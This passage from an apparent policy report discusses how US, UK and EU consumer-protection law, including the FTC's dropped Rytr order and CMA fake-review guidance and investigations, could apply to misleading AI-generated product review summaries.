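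The FTC also dropped a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that people could use to generate reviews. One user had produced over 83,000 reviews for packing and moving services, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), but the FTC had not alleged that any of Rytr's reviews appeared online. The FTC reopened the case after the White House told it to reconsider orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

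Another law firm's commentary, Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), interprets the decision as a move away from tools that people could misuse and toward the misuse itself. Under that approach, a shop that publishes a misleading summary could still be a target. But an agency instructed not to burden AI may be reluctant to bring a test case over an accidental slant.

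### Britain and the EU

British law deals with summaries more directly. It bans publishing "consumer review information" in a misleading way, and the CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025) gives "overall summaries" as an example, alongside star ratings and rankings. The law treats a violation as automatically unfair, so the CMA shouldn't need an experiment to show that a summary changed what people bought.

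The guidance also mentions AI-generated review summaries. A site that finds fake reviews has to remove them and correct any summary those reviews influenced. This would help with the problem Zhai and Ching described on Amazon, where fake reviews seem to influence summaries disproportionately.

The CMA is less explicit about summaries that distort genuine reviews, but it objects to highlighting positive reviews that don't reflect what reviewers report overall. The same objection should apply when an AI model is equally selective. Publishers also have to assess the risk of misleading review information and take "reasonable and proportionate" steps to prevent it. A shop that never compares its summaries with the reviews would have trouble showing that it had met these duties.

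Since a 2019 amendment, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has banned traders from misrepresenting consumer reviews to promote products. The kettle summary could plausibly fall under that ban, although the amendment predates today's AI summaries. The directive also bans, more generally, misleading statements and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision. The San Diego experiment would be more useful under that provision, which resembles the FTC's test.

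The CMA opened five investigations in March 2026, which its *Fake and misleading reviews* describes as part of a crackdown on fake reviews and misleading star ratings. The one closest to a slanted summary is about whether the food delivery company Just Eat's system inflated the star ratings of certain restaurants and grocers, according to the CMA's *Just Eat* (2026). Ratings and summaries belong to the same legal category, so a decision against Just Eat would make it easier to challenge an inflated summary. All five investigations were still open in mid-October, when Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, promised an update in the coming months.
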